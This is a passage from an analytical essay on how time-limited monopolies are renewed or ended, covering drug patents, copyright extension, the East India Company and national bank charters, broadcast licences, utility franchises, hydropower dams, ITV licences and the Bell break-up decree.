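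Feldman's results are compatible with Hemphill and Sampat's, because companies very often try to lengthen their protection and challengers undo much of the gain. These attempts can still do harm. Hemphill and Sampat date competition from the generic's approval, although sales can start later, and an average can hide long delays for a few expensive drugs. Biologics also lack the reward for the first challenger, as Easterbrook notes, so challenges may not limit protection for a drug like Humira to about thirteen years, as they do for most drugs. Even where challenges work, the public pays for years of litigation to reach a date that Congress could have written into the law.

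### The position in 2025 and 2026

Hemphill and Sampat suggested in 2025 that companies could list just one patent per drug and recover all the time they lost to trials. Congress has been considering narrower changes. R Street Institute's *Patent Thickets, Product Hops, and Skinny Labels* (2026) listed six bipartisan bills pending in October. One of them, the ETHIC Act, would limit a company to suing a would-be competitor over one patent in each group linked by terminal disclaimers. A company files a terminal disclaimer to get a patent on an obvious variation of something it has already patented, and the disclaimer ties the patents to a single expiry date. Under the bill, the competitor would have fewer patents to fight, but the group's expiry date would stay the same.

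In June, the Senate's health committee advanced two bills aimed at brand-name drug companies (McDermott, 2026, *Anti-Pharma Patent Bills Advance During Senate HELP Committee Hearing*). After a Judiciary Committee hearing in November, IPPI (2026), a research centre at the University of Akron, wrote to the committee that generics still arrive roughly thirteen to fourteen years after a drug's launch, regardless of how many patents cover it. On 4 December, C4IP (2026), a coalition that campaigns for strong patents, urged congressional leaders to keep six drug-patent bills out of any year-end package, arguing that the bills would discourage investment in new medicines and eventually raise prices.

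If only some uses of a drug are still under patent, a generic company can leave the patented uses off its label. Hikma did this with its copy of Vascepa, Amarin's heart drug. Amarin sued, arguing that Hikma's label, press releases and marketing still encouraged doctors to prescribe the copy for the patented use. In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with Hikma, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Hikma Pharmaceuticals USA Inc. v. Amarin* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Protects 'Skinny Label' Generic Drug Pathway* (2026) describes the ruling as raising the bar for such lawsuits. A patent on a new use is therefore less likely to keep a copy off the market for uses no longer under patent.

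### Twenty more years for every copyright

American copyright holders got Congress to lengthen the term itself. In October 1998, about two months before works from 1923 were due to lose protection, Congress passed the Sonny Bono Copyright Term Extension Act, which added twenty years to existing and new copyrights. The term for older published works rose from seventy-five years to ninety-five, and the term for an author's new book rose from fifty years after the author's death to seventy.

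Extending an existing copyright cannot encourage anyone to create a work that already exists. Eric Eldred, who published old books free on the internet, challenged the Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998. The US Constitution allows copyright only for "limited Times", and Eldred's lawyers argued that a series of extensions could make it perpetual in practice. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld the Act by seven votes to two. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a term could be changed and still be limited, and that Congress had applied its earlier extensions to existing copyrights too.

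Seventeen economists, including Kenneth Arrow and Milton Friedman, had told the Court that the extra years added very little incentive to create new works. They estimated that the present value of an author's earnings would rise by less than 1 per cent. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later objected that even a small increase could matter if many works were close to being worth producing.

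The formula for the value of a patent term also shows why existing copyright holders cared much more about longer terms than new authors did. Suppose a film earns $1 million every year and its owner discounts future income at 7 per cent. If the copyright is about to expire, twenty more years are worth $10.8 million today. For a new film with the same yearly earnings, extending the term from seventy-five years to ninety-five adds only about $56,000 to a value of $14.2 million. Most films earn less as they age, which would make the gain for a new film even smaller.

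Owners of valuable old works therefore had a strong reason to lobby, and Disney, whose first Mickey Mouse films date from 1928, was among those that did. A longer term hurt readers, small publishers and others who mostly did not know which old works they would have used. The lobby also had an argument unrelated to incentives. In 1993 the European Union had moved to a term of seventy years after the author's death, and its members could deny the longer term to American works unless the United States matched it. The House passed the bill by voice vote and the Senate by unanimous consent, so no member had to record a vote.

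Twenty years later, the owners of old works had about as much money at stake, but Congress passed no further general extension. In January 2018, the American record companies' trade body told the news site Ars Technica that it was not pursuing one. Works from 1923 entered the public domain on 1 January 2019, and another year's works have followed each January. The first Mickey Mouse films lost protection in 2024.

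Circumstances had changed since 1998. The European Union had not lengthened its general term again, so there was no gap to close. Free online libraries had given many more people a use for old works, and those people had shown they could organise. In January 2012 Wikipedia closed its English-language site for a day to protest against two online piracy bills, and Congress shelved both. Disney also had less to lose than the value of its early films might suggest, because it kept its copyrights in later versions of Mickey Mouse and its trademarks in the character.

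It is hard to say which of these mattered most, because no one campaigned publicly for another extension. But the default favoured the opponents of an extension, since the works of 1923 would lose protection at the end of 2018 unless Congress passed a new law.

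## The East India Company and the national banks: charters up for renewal

A charter creates a company and grants it rights from the government. In the eighteenth century, Britain granted its most valuable monopolies through charters of limited length, and sold the holders extensions when a term ran out or a war left the Treasury short of money. The United States copied this model for two national banks, but neither bank's charter was renewed.

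### The price of the Asian trade

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan. The monopoly was weak at first, because the charter let the monarch cancel it on two years' notice. *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (Bogart, 2017) describes how the Stuart kings licensed rival traders in the Company's territory anyway. In 1641 Charles I also took the Company's stock of pepper, worth £63,283, as a forced loan. The Company never recovered about half of the money.

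By 1697 the monopoly was practically up for auction. William III needed money for a war with France, and the Company offered to lend him £500,000 at 4 per cent. A rival group offered £2 million at 8 per cent in exchange for the exclusive right, and it won. The two companies merged in 1709, when Queen Anne's government was fighting another war and demanded a further interest-free loan of £1.2 million. That raised the government's debt to the merged company to £3.2 million and lowered the average interest rate from 8 per cent to 5.

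In return, the government guaranteed the monopoly for at least eighteen years. After that, the monopoly continued by default unless the government gave three years' notice and repaid everything it owed the Company. In 1710 that debt was about 60 per cent of a year's government revenue. A new loan therefore bought the Company more time and also made the monopoly more expensive to end.

The main extensions up to 1793 were as follows:

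| Year | Monopoly guaranteed until at least | What the Company agreed to give |
|---|---|---|
| 1709 | 1727 | £1.2m loan without interest |
| 1730 | 1769 | £200,000, and a lower interest rate on the £3.2m debt |
| 1744 | 1780 | £1m loan at 3% |
| 1781 | 1791 | £400,000, and three-quarters of any dividends above 8% |
| 1793 | 1813 | £500,000 a year towards its own debts to the government, after a 10% dividend |

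In 1730 merchants from London, Bristol and Liverpool tried to take over the East India Company's trade. They offered to refinance the government's entire £3.2 million debt to the Company at a lower interest rate, and proposed a new company that would license any trader for a fee. The House of Commons rejected their petition by 223 votes to 138. The Company kept its charter but had to accept a lower interest rate, so the rival bid probably raised the price of renewal.

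The government had less bargaining power in 1781. The prime minister, Lord North, first asked for a loan of £2 million, then for £1.4 million, and then threatened to end the charter. He settled for £400,000, which the Company did not pay in full. Bogart attributes this partly to the French threat to India, where the Company paid for the defending army, and partly to the Company's influence in Parliament, where more than sixty members looked after its interests by the 1780s. Nobody else was ready to take over the Company's work, so North could hardly carry out his threat.

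### How renewal narrowed the Company's monopoly

These early renewals changed the price of the monopoly but not its scope. The charters of 1793, 1813, 1833 and 1853 then "successively whittled away" the Company's commercial rights, according to UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*, though some cut far more than others.

In the talks before the 1793 act, Manchester manufacturers wanted a cheaper way to send cotton cloth to India, and Liverpool merchants wanted the ships to leave from their own port rather than London. Henry Dundas, who negotiated for the government, was open to free trade in exports but wanted to keep the monopoly on imports, because the Company's cargoes were the best way to bring its Indian tax revenue home. The act extended the monopoly for twenty years and made the Company set aside 3,000 tons of shipping a year for British manufactured goods, a small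 amount compared with the whole trade. The Company also promised to pay £500,000 a year, but most of those payments were never made.

The 1813 act opened the India trade to private merchants but left the Company its monopoly of trade with China. Liverpool and Manchester again led the campaign, which was larger and more united than before and sent Parliament 130 petitions. Lord Melville, who helped to regulate the Company, had given the campaigners a good argument in 1811. He said the monopoly was unjust to both countries if the Company traded more expensively than private merchants, and unnecessary if it traded well, because its capital and experience would let it beat competitors.

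The government had also come to depend less on duties from Indian goods and more on duties from Chinese tea. In 1790 customs duties on the Company's goods other than tea, which came mainly from India, supplied 4 per cent of government revenue. By 1810 they supplied 0.2 per cent, while the share from duties on Chinese tea had risen from 1.9 to 4.5 per cent. Parliament opened the Indian trade, which by then brought the Treasury little revenue, and kept the Company's monopoly on the tea trade.

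The Company was also unlucky in its timing. In April 1812, 57 per cent of its MPs sided with the government of Spencer Perceval. An assassin killed Perceval in May, and after an autumn election only 28 per cent of the Company's MPs sided with the new government. Between the end of May and the following March, when the Commons began to debate the charter, the Company's shares fell by 6.4 per cent relative to those of the Bank of England. By 1818 the share of its MPs on the government's side had risen to 66 per cent. If the charter had expired five years later, it might have met a friendlier House of Commons, although the manufacturing towns were growing stronger.

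In 1833 the Company lost its monopoly on the China trade and, as Eyles points out in *Abolition of the East India Company's monopoly, 1833*, the right to trade at all. Eyles thinks the free traders of the ports and industrial towns never really understood the China trade, but they were numerous and loud. The Company went on governing India. By 1853 it had no trading monopoly left to lose, and that year's act set no new term, so the Company would govern until Parliament decided otherwise. Parliament ended the Company's rule in 1858, after the Indian Rebellion.

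The record only partly supports the idea that renewal narrows a monopoly step by step. From 1709 until 1793 renewal prolonged the Company's monopoly, and the Company kept some of it for another forty years. Renewal dates gave opponents an occasion to organise and let ministers change the terms without breaking a promise. But opponents gained little until their industries had grown and the revenue from India had shrunk.

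### The Bank of England renews early

The Bank of England began in 1694 with a similar exchange. Its investors lent the government money for the war with France and in return received privileges, including status as the government's preferred bank (Goodhart, 2018, in *The Bank of England, 1694-2017*). From 1708 no other bank in England with more than six partners could issue notes, which kept the Bank's competitors small.

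Broz (1998), in *The Origins of Central Banking*, calls this kind of bargain "credit for rents", where rents are profits that competition would otherwise remove. A war costs a great deal in a few years, and paying for it with sudden taxes does more damage than borrowing and repaying in peacetime. But lenders worry that the government will default after the war. If one bank handles most of the government's borrowing, a government that defaults on its debt to that bank will struggle to get another loan.

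A national bank makes government borrowing cheaper, which benefits the whole country, so no single investor has much reason to pay for setting one up. A monopoly solves this problem by giving the founders a profit they do not have to share. Afterwards the bank relies on the government to protect its monopoly, while the government needs to borrow from the bank to pay for its next war.

The bargain also helps explain why the charter had a limited term. A government that sold a perpetual monopoly in its first war would have had less to sell in the second. By the formula for patent terms, a twenty-one-year monopoly is worth 65 per cent of a perpetual one at a discount rate of 5 per cent, so the state could sell most of the value and still have some left to sell later.

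Governments often sold extensions early, however, because they needed money for wars before charters ran out. According to an old account that Ellis reproduces on a blog, the Bank lent £400,000 without interest during Queen Anne's reign and in return secured its privileges until at least 1732. Parliament added ten more years in 1713, when the existing guarantee still had nineteen years to run.

Selling early lowers the price. At the same discount rate, ten years of monopoly starting now are worth 39 per cent of a perpetual monopoly, but ten years starting nineteen years from now are worth only 15 per cent. A government short of cash might still accept the lower price to get the money immediately.

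Later renewals followed the same pattern. An act of 1742 gave the Bank another twenty-one years. Grant's *The Great Metropolis* (1837) reports that in 1764 the Bank lent £1 million without interest and paid a further £110,000 for an extension to 1786. The charter was next renewed in 1781, during the American war and five years before it was due to expire. An old textbook on the website Chest of Books lists fifteen renewals between 1697 and 1844, roughly one every ten years, and about half of the dates fall in wartime. The count may be a little high, since Grant mentions no change to the charter in the years just before 1764.

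Goodhart describes each renewal as a chance for the government to "try to extort further favourable financing". O'Brien and Palma (2020), in *Not an ordinary bank but a great engine of state*, accept that the Bank invested more in government debt around renewals. But they also find that it refused the government credit on numerous occasions, even during wars, and they argue that lending was often in the Bank's interest whether or not a renewal was near. The loans in the renewal acts therefore look like payment for the charter, though the Bank's other lending may have been ordinary business.

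The Bank's monopoly narrowed too, though not always at a renewal. In 1826, in the middle of a term, Parliament limited its special right over notes to within 65 miles of London, because people blamed the many small country banks for financial instability. Large banks that issued no notes began to open in London in 1833. When the charter came up again in 1844, the prime minister, Robert Peel, gave his cabinet three options: leave everything as it was, give the issue of notes to an independent public board, or split the Bank into one department for notes and another for banking. The cabinet chose the split, which the Bank found easier to accept than losing the right to issue notes. The same act stopped any new bank from issuing notes, which strengthened that part of the Bank's monopoly at its last major renewal.

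### Two American charters

Alexander Hamilton, the US Treasury secretary, modeled the charter of the Bank of the United States on the Bank of England's. Congress chartered the Bank in 1791 for twenty years, which James Madison thought too long for an untried institution. The Bank alone held the federal government's deposits and had branches across the country, and the government accepted no other bank's notes for federal taxes. It did not have a monopoly of banking, because state governments could still charter their own banks.

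The Bank's shareholders asked for a renewal in 1808, three years before the charter expired. Albert Gallatin, then Treasury secretary, supported them but waited almost a year to reply, until Thomas Jefferson, who disliked the Bank, had left the presidency. Congress did nothing until January 1810 and did not seriously debate the matter until January 1811 (Hill, *The First Bank of the United States*). The House rejected renewal by one vote. The Senate tied 17 to 17, and Vice President George Clinton broke the tie against the Bank. It closed on 3 March 1811, the day before its charter expired. Congress refused to give it extra time to wind up its affairs (Philadelphia Fed, *The First Bank of the United States*).

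Congress chartered a second Bank of the United States in 1816, again for twenty years. By 1828 it was the largest corporation in the country and made about a fifth of all loans to businesses and farmers. President Andrew Jackson distrusted the bank. Its president, Nicholas Biddle, applied for renewal in January 1832, four years early, because he thought Jackson would be much more willing to veto the bill after winning that year's election.

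Jackson had asked for ten reforms, and the bill Congress passed contained seven of them, according to *The Bank War* (Wells 2023). He vetoed it in July. The Senate voted 22 to 19 to override the veto (*National bank veto*, Kris Yotam's wiki), six votes short of the required two-thirds. Jackson then won the election easily.

Andrew Jackson acted before the charter ran out. The charter let the Treasury secretary move the government's money elsewhere, and Secretary Roger Taney, who later decided the Charles River Bridge case, used this power in late 1833. Federal deposits at the Bank fell from $7.5 million in November to about $2 million the following March. Taney sent the money to state banks, including one in Baltimore in which he held shares.

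Biddle responded by cutting loans, hoping the hardship would force Jackson to give in. This angered business owners and supported Jackson's argument that one company had too much power. In April 1834 the House voted against renewing the charter, which expired in 1836.

### Why renewal failed in America

It mattered a great deal that the American charters expired unless Congress renewed them. If they had instead continued until Congress passed a law to end them, the second Bank would have survived 1832, because its opponents had no majority in either chamber and Jackson would have had no bill to veto. In 1811 the first Bank's opponents had a majority of one in each chamber, but a bill to close it would have gone to President Madison. ABA Banking Journal (2024) reports that he had changed his mind and favoured renewal because the Bank had worked so well, so the first Bank would probably have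 survived too.

Renewing the American bank's charter required the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. British ministers usually led the majority in the Commons, so the people who negotiated a charter's price could also secure the votes. Biddle had no such partner, and could satisfy Congress but still lose to President Jackson, who saw the charter as a gift to the rich. In the *Bank Veto Message*, Jackson called the original charter a "gratuity of many millions" to the shareholders and valued the renewal at another seven million dollars or more.

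The first Bank of the United States faced opposition from state banks, a kind of opponent the Bank of England did not have. When it wanted to slow lending, it collected state banks' notes and demanded gold or silver for them, which forced those banks to issue fewer. The state banks resented this power and lobbied against renewal. The country had three banks when Hamilton proposed the national bank, and many more by 1811.

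Broz expects this conflict in any federal country. A state government can charge more for a bank charter, or benefit more from it in other ways, if no national bank competes with the holder, so it has a reason to oppose a national bank. In England, no local government had bank charters to sell.

The federal government also had little need to borrow when the two charters came up for renewal. It had largely repaid its debts from the War of Independence by 1811, and it paid off the national debt in January 1835. If governments renew charters in exchange for credit, both American banks were offering something the government did not want. The charter of 1816, by contrast, came just after an expensive war. The timing fits Broz's theory well, but three decisions are very few, and constitutional objections to a national bank predated all three.

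### What followed each lapse

The United States went to war with Britain in June 1812, fifteen months after the first Bank's charter lapsed and the Bank closed. The government therefore had to borrow through state banks, which issued far more notes and made far more loans, and prices rose. In 1814 many of these banks stopped exchanging their notes for gold and silver. In 1816 Madison, who had opposed the first Bank in Congress, signed the law that created the second.

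ABA Banking Journal, a magazine for American bankers, is probably too harsh in calling the refusal to renew a contender for the most irresponsible act of Congress in US history. The war itself cut off trade, made imports more expensive and reduced the customs duties that provided most federal revenue. Having a national bank also didn't guarantee that gold payments would continue. The Bank of England suspended them from 1797 to 1821, during and after Britain's long war with France. However, O'Brien and Palma credit the Bank's reputation and independence with making that suspension work. The charter's lapse in 1811 may not have caused the American suspension, but it left the country without an institution that could have made the suspension more orderly.

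The Panic of 1837 followed the second lapse, and a depression lasted until the mid-1840s. Wells thinks the absence of a central bank was a key cause, along with others at home and abroad. The economist Jane Knodell, whom Wells cites, argued in 2006 that the end of the second Bank left a mismatch between regional supply and demand for banking, especially in the Northwest and Southwest. State banks also put more money into land development and public works, which the national bank had avoided. Another economist, Eric Hilt, points to the federal deposits. Ordinary depositors might have withdrawn their money from a reckless bank, but the government left its money in place and did not monitor the bank.

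Hilt's point counts against the way Jackson replaced the Bank more than against the charter's expiry. Jackson chose to move the deposits three years before the charter ended, and his officials could have supervised the banks that received them. Having a national bank did not prevent crises either. In *The Second Bank of the United States*, Hill describes how the Bank lent too freely in its first years and then pulled back too quickly, which set off a panic and deepened the slump of 1819.

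The country then had no central bank for more than seventy-five years and went through several banking crises. Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913 and extended its charter indefinitely in 1927, so it would not close if a later Congress failed to agree on a renewal.

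## Broadcast licences and utility franchises: why incumbents keep them

An American broadcasting licence, like the charters of the two national banks, lasts for a set number of years, and the holder must apply to renew it. Both banks closed when their charters ran out, but television stations almost never lose their licences to a rival, and unlike the East India Company, they do not have to buy each extension. Lawyers call a current holder's advantage over challengers a renewal expectancy. In broadcasting, this advantage developed over half a century, mostly against the wording of the law.

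### From open contest to presumption

Congress began licensing radio stations in 1927, with licences that expired after three years. Under the Communications Act of 1934, which set up the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), terms stayed short and a licence gave its holder no right to the frequency after it expired. In *Ashbacker* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled that if two applicants want the same frequency, the FCC must compare them in one full hearing. In principle, every station had to compete for its licence again every three years.

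A challenger's chance of winning a station's licence at renewal depended on how much weight the FCC gave to the station's record. For example, a local newspaper might own a television station with sound but unexceptional service and leave managers to run it. A challenger who owns no other media might promise more local news and plan to run the station in person.

| Test | What decides the case | Likely result |
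|---|---|---|
| *Hearst* decision, 1951 | An ordinary record, plus doubt about the challenger's promises, outweighs the station's other faults | Station keeps the licence |
| *WHDH* decision, 1969 | An average record earns no credit, so ownership decides | Challenger wins |
| FCC policy of 1970 | "Substantial" service without serious deficiencies ends the hearing | Station keeps the licence, and nobody examines the challenger's plans |
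| *Central Florida* decision, 1982 | The better the record, the more it weighs against everything else | A close case that the station probably wins |
| Section 309(k), 1996 | Acceptable service, no serious violations and no pattern of abuse | Station keeps the licence, and the challenger cannot apply |

The FCC reasoned in a 1951 case that a broadcaster's past performance is the most reliable predictor of its future performance. In *Citizens Communications Center v. Federal Communications Commission* (Wright, 1971), a federal appeals court accepted this premise but observed that it gave the licence holder "a virtually insuperable advantage", since a challenger could offer only promises, which the FCC could always doubt.

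WHDH, a Boston television station owned by a newspaper, was the exception. In 1969 the FCC gave its channel to a challenger whose owners had fewer other media interests and would take more part in running the station. The appeals court upheld the decision partly because WHDH was unusual in holding only a four-month licence, issued after an earlier breach of the rules on fair hearings. The decision still alarmed the industry, and one trade magazine ran the headline "$3 Billion in Stations Down the Drain".

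Senator John Pastore then introduced a bill to stop anyone applying for a station's frequency until the FCC had refused to renew the station's licence. More than 100 congressmen and 23 senators quickly backed it. The *New York Times* compared the idea to an election law that let nobody run for office until the incumbent had been impeached. Citizens' groups objected that it would shut minorities out of station ownership in most large communities, and the bill slowed down in the Senate. In January 1970 the FCC adopted much the same rule on its own, as a policy statement.

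After the new policy took effect, nobody filed a competing application against a television station for more than a year. An application for a station in a large city could cost as much as $250,000 to prepare, and few people would spend that if the FCC was unlikely to read it. The appeals court struck the policy down in June 1971 because it denied challengers the full hearing that the Act promised. Wright agreed that a superior record should count heavily, but asked how a challenger could prove it was better without a hearing.

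### The reasons for favouring the holder

The FCC then had to decide how much a good record should count when it did hold a hearing. The test case was Cowles, which ran Channel 2 in Daytona Beach, Florida. Cowles had moved its main studio without permission, related companies had been involved in mail fraud, and the challenger did better on ownership. The FCC renewed the licence anyway. In 1978 the appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Wilkey, sent the case back because the FCC had not properly explained how it weighed these faults against Cowles's record.

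The FCC reconsidered, explained its decision at length and renewed the licence again, and this time the court accepted the result. Wilkey (1982), in *Central Florida Enterprises, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, approved a sliding scale on which minimal service earned no preference, substantial service earned some and superior service earned more. He repeated the FCC's three reasons for having a renewal expectancy. First, a challenger's plans may prove worse than the service viewers already have. Second, stations will invest more in good programmes if they expect to keep their licences. Third, treating holders and challengers as equals might haphazardly reshuffle ownership across the industry, since a challenger can always design an application to beat the holder on ownership.

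The strongest reason for renewing a licence is that the prospect of renewal encourages the holder to keep investing. A station with one year left and no hope of renewal would have little reason to build a newsroom. Any fixed term weakens the incentive to invest as it nears its end, but this matters less for patents, because a patent holder has usually done most of the work by the time the patent expires, while a broadcaster has to keep producing. The argument that newcomers are less tested than the incumbent is weaker, because it applies in every field and would justify renewing any licence whose holder had not failed outright.

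Wilkey was also uneasy about the results. By 1982, no television licensee had ever lost its licence in a comparative challenge, though the court evidently did not count WHDH, which had a four-month licence. The FCC's lawyer conceded that nobody would challenge a station that seemed far above average, so the stations that faced challenges were not typical. Wilkey wrote that viewers would be baffled to learn that the worst stations were "so good that they never need replacing".

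A month before the ruling, the FCC had refused to renew a radio licence on comparative grounds for the first time since at least 1961. Wilkey took some comfort from this, but the decision was overturned on appeal, and the owner, Simon Geller, kept the station. Broadcasters were more likely to lose a licence for misconduct. RKO General lost its Boston television station in 1982 after the courts upheld a finding that it had not been candid with the FCC.

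### A renewal without rivals

In 1996 Congress settled the argument in the broadcasters' favour with section 309(k) of the Communications Act. Under it, the FCC "shall" renew a licence if the station has served the public interest during its term, committed no serious violations and shown no pattern of abuse. The FCC may not consider whether another applicant would serve the public better, and it may accept other applications for the channel only after refusing a renewal. This is essentially Pastore's bill, which Congress combined with licences of up to eight years.

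Refusing to renew a licence is slow. The process includes a period for public comment, a full hearing before an administrative law judge and a possible appeal to the whole Commission, according to a document on the FCC's website, and the loser can then go to court. The licence stays in force throughout. Szóka and Cohn (2026) describe a 1970s example in *Opposition of TechFreedom to Petitions to Deny*. Leflore Broadcasting's licence was due to expire in June 1973, but the FCC did not decide the case until 1977, and an appeal lasted until 1980. The wait for the FCC's decision alone was longer than the three-year licence term the law then allowed.

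A broadcasting licence therefore expires by default only if the holder fails to apply for renewal. Once the holder has applied, delay benefits the holder. Law360's *DC Circ. Tells FCC To Respond In Fox Philly License Case* reports that an advocacy group challenged the licence of Fox's Philadelphia station, lost before the FCC's staff, and then had to ask a court to make the full Commission consider its case. The FCC asked the court to refuse, according to Law360's *FCC Denies It's Foot-Dragging Review Of Philly TV License*.

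### The early review of ABC's licences

A regulator can also require a broadcaster to apply for renewal early. On 28 April 2026 the FCC ordered the eight television stations that ABC owns to apply within thirty days, at least two years ahead of schedule, citing possible "unlawful discrimination". The day before, President Donald Trump had told ABC to fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel over a joke about the president and his wife, according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026).

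None of the eight licences was due to expire before 2028, and the one for New York runs until June 2031. Apart from an order to another company the previous day, the FCC had not demanded an early renewal application since 1972, when it asked Leflore for one only seven months before its licence expired. ABC (2026) said in its lawsuit that such applications usually take months to prepare.

Szóka and Cohn, who work for a group that supports ABC in the dispute, argue that the FCC was trying to revoke the licences without the safeguards of a revocation. To revoke a licence mid-term, the FCC must prove that the holder broke the rules wilfully or repeatedly, whereas in a renewal the holder must show that it has served the public. The FCC's notice implied that if ABC lost, its channels would become available at once. But in 1958 the FCC had assured a radio station that an early review could, at worst,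 prevent it from getting a new licence when the old one expired.

On 25 November a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, temporarily blocked the FCC's early review of ABC's licences because ABC was likely to prove that the review was retaliation for protected speech. AliKhan said "This is not a close case" (Kunzelman and Bedayn, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC*). The judge declined to forbid other, unspecified threats against the network, and the FCC said it expected to win eventually. The ruling rests on free speech, so it does not settle when the FCC may call in a licence early.

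The dispute points to a reason for a strong renewal expectancy that is not among the FCC's three. A regulator with wide discretion over renewal can use it to influence what a broadcaster airs. Wright had recognised this danger in 1971 but trusted the courts to deal with it. Section 309(k) protects mediocre stations from better rivals, but it also gives a station that has annoyed the government a fairly clear test to meet.

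### Bidding for a monopoly

Another way to choose between a holder and its rivals is to ask for bids, as the economist Harold Demsetz argued in *Why Regulate Utilities?* (1968). Laying two sets of water pipes or cables down the same street is usually wasteful, so one company ends up serving the whole town. Most economists had concluded that the government must then regulate that company's prices, but Demsetz replied that companies can still compete for the right to serve the town. If the town gives the franchise to whoever offers customers the lowest price, and there are enough bidders who do not collude, the winner will charge little more than its costs.

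Suppose a cable network for 20,000 households costs £20 million to build and £100 per household a year to run. Ignoring interest, a company with a ten-year franchise needs another £100 per household a year to recover the building cost. Competition for the franchise should push the winning bid down to about £200 per household a year, even though the winner will then have no rivals for ten years.

Oliver Williamson's 1976 reply concentrated on what happens after a franchise is awarded. Demsetz had deliberately set aside the durability of equipment and the uncertainty of the future, which Williamson thought were central to the problem. When the franchise in the example comes up for renewal, the holder's network may last another ten years. A rival that has to build its own still needs £200. The holder, which has recovered the cost of its network, can bid £199, win, and earn almost £2 million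 a year above its running costs.

A town could try to make the contest fairer by requiring the franchise holder to sell its network to the winning bidder, but someone would have to set the price. The holder has an incentive to overstate what the network cost and how well it has been maintained, and a rival cannot easily inspect underground cables. The holder also has trained staff and knows which streets flood, where the faults are and how many customers pay late. A rival without this knowledge may bid too much, so cautious rivals will bid low or stay away.

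Williamson's main example was Oakland, California, which gave its cable franchise to Focus Cable in 1970. Focus had offered basic service at $1.70 a month, and the next-lowest bid was $3.48. Construction fell behind schedule, costs exceeded the estimates and fewer households signed up than Focus had expected. Focus asked for easier terms, and the city largely agreed, because replacing the company would have meant more delay, probable lawsuits and an admission that officials had chosen badly.

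Oakland was one troubled franchise in a young industry. The economist Mark Zupan reported in 1989 that, across cable as a whole, only seven of 3,516 renewal decisions (0.2 per cent) had replaced the existing operator. The figure fits Williamson's argument, but it doesn't prove that towns got a bad deal, since an operator that fears losing its franchise may offer good terms to keep it. Federal law also favoured operators. From 1984, a city that went through the formal renewal process had to judge the operator's own record and proposal, and could refuse only on limited grounds.

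### Dams on annual licences

American hydropower dams have the same problem in an extreme form, because a rival can hardly build a second dam in the same place. The Federal Power Act limits a licence to fifty years. When it expires, the federal government can take over the dam by paying the owner's net investment and certain damages, or the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can relicense it to the same owner or a different one. Since 1986 the law has also barred transferring a dam to a new owner because of insignificant differences between competing applications.

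If the government has done none of these things by the expiry date, the regulator must issue the holder an annual licence on the old terms, and another every year until it decides. The rule makes sense because a dam holds back a lake and supplies electricity, so it can't stop operating on the day its licence runs out. But it also leaves the holder with little reason to want a quick decision, particularly if the new licence will be stricter.

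The city of Tacoma, in Washington State, got a fifty-year licence in 1924 for its Cushman project, which diverted nearly all the water of the North Fork of the Skokomish River to generate power. The licence expired in 1974, but the city didn't get a new one, which required it to leave more water in the river, until 1998. For those twenty-four years the project ran on annual licences, and the Skokomish tribe downstream lived with terms from the 1920s. If an annual licence cost more each year, or imposed modern environmental conditions, the project would keep supplying power and the holder would have less to gain from delay.

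### How Thames Television lost

Incumbents sometimes lose. Thames Television had broadcast to London on weekdays since 1968 and was one of the best-known companies in ITV, Britain's main commercial network. Under the Broadcasting Act 1990, all the ITV licences expired together at the end of 1992, and companies had to make sealed bids for the new ones. Thames bid about £33 million a year and lost to Carlton, a newcomer that bid about £43 million.

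The auction gave the holder's record less weight than an American renewal does. Every applicant had to pass a test of programme quality, and the licence then went to the highest bidder among those that passed. The regulator could accept a lower bid in exceptional circumstances, but never did. Thames's years of popular programmes helped it pass the quality test, but they didn't count in the bidding, and Carlton, which also passed, bid more. A third applicant bid more than Carlton but failed the quality test.

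Carlton also avoided most of the disadvantages that Williamson described. It did not need Thames's studios, because it planned to buy its programmes from independent producers. A separate company owned the transmitters and would serve whoever held the licence. Thames survived as a producer and kept selling programmes to ITV, so viewers lost less than they would have if the company had closed.

Even so, only four of the sixteen existing companies lost their licences. Two of those four had bid more than the winners, but the regulator did not believe they could afford their bids. Companies with no rival had no need to bid high. Central, which served the Midlands, kept one of the largest licences for £2,000 a year plus a share of its advertising revenue.

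Britain's 1990 Act let the winning bidders apply to renew their licences without another auction, and regulators have renewed them ever since. The current licences run until the end of 2034.

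## The Bell companies: restrictions lifted when conditions were met

The break-up of the Bell System in 1984 created regional telephone companies. A court order kept them out of long-distance calls and several other businesses until they could prove that they met a stated condition. Unlike the rights of broadcasters and dam owners, the ban had no set date for review. It was not an exclusive right, but it had a condition trigger, and the courts and regulators left a detailed record of how the trigger worked.

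### A ban with a way out

Before 1984 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) and its subsidiaries, together called the Bell System, provided about 80 per cent of local telephone service in the United States and almost all long-distance service, according to Hausman, Leonard and Sidak, in *Does Bell Company Entry into Long-Distance Telecommunications Benefit Consumers?* The Bell System also made most of its own equipment. A rival such as MCI could carry calls between cities by microwave, but it needed Bell's local wires to reach its customers. The FCC ordered Bell to provide MCI with connections in 1971, 1973 and 1974. MCI did not get everything it needed until 1978, after an appeals court intervened.

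The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, and they settled in the last weeks of an eleven-month trial. Judge Harold Greene approved the settlement, known as a consent decree, in August 1982. AT&T kept its long-distance and manufacturing businesses and gave up its local companies, which passed to seven regional companies. The decree barred the regional companies from long-distance service, telephone equipment manufacturing, information services (such as databases that customers reach by telephone) and almost every other business outside local telephone service. Without the long-distance ban, a regional company could have entered that market and treated MCI just as AT&T had.

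Greene insisted on a way to lift the bans. Under section VIII(C) of the decree, the court had to lift a ban if a regional company showed that there was "no substantial possibility" that it could use its local monopoly to "impede competition" in the new market. Like the county's bridge clause without a backstop, this left the restriction in place unless a company proved its case to a judge. The Justice Department also promised to report every three years on whether the bans were still needed.

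### How the courts read the test

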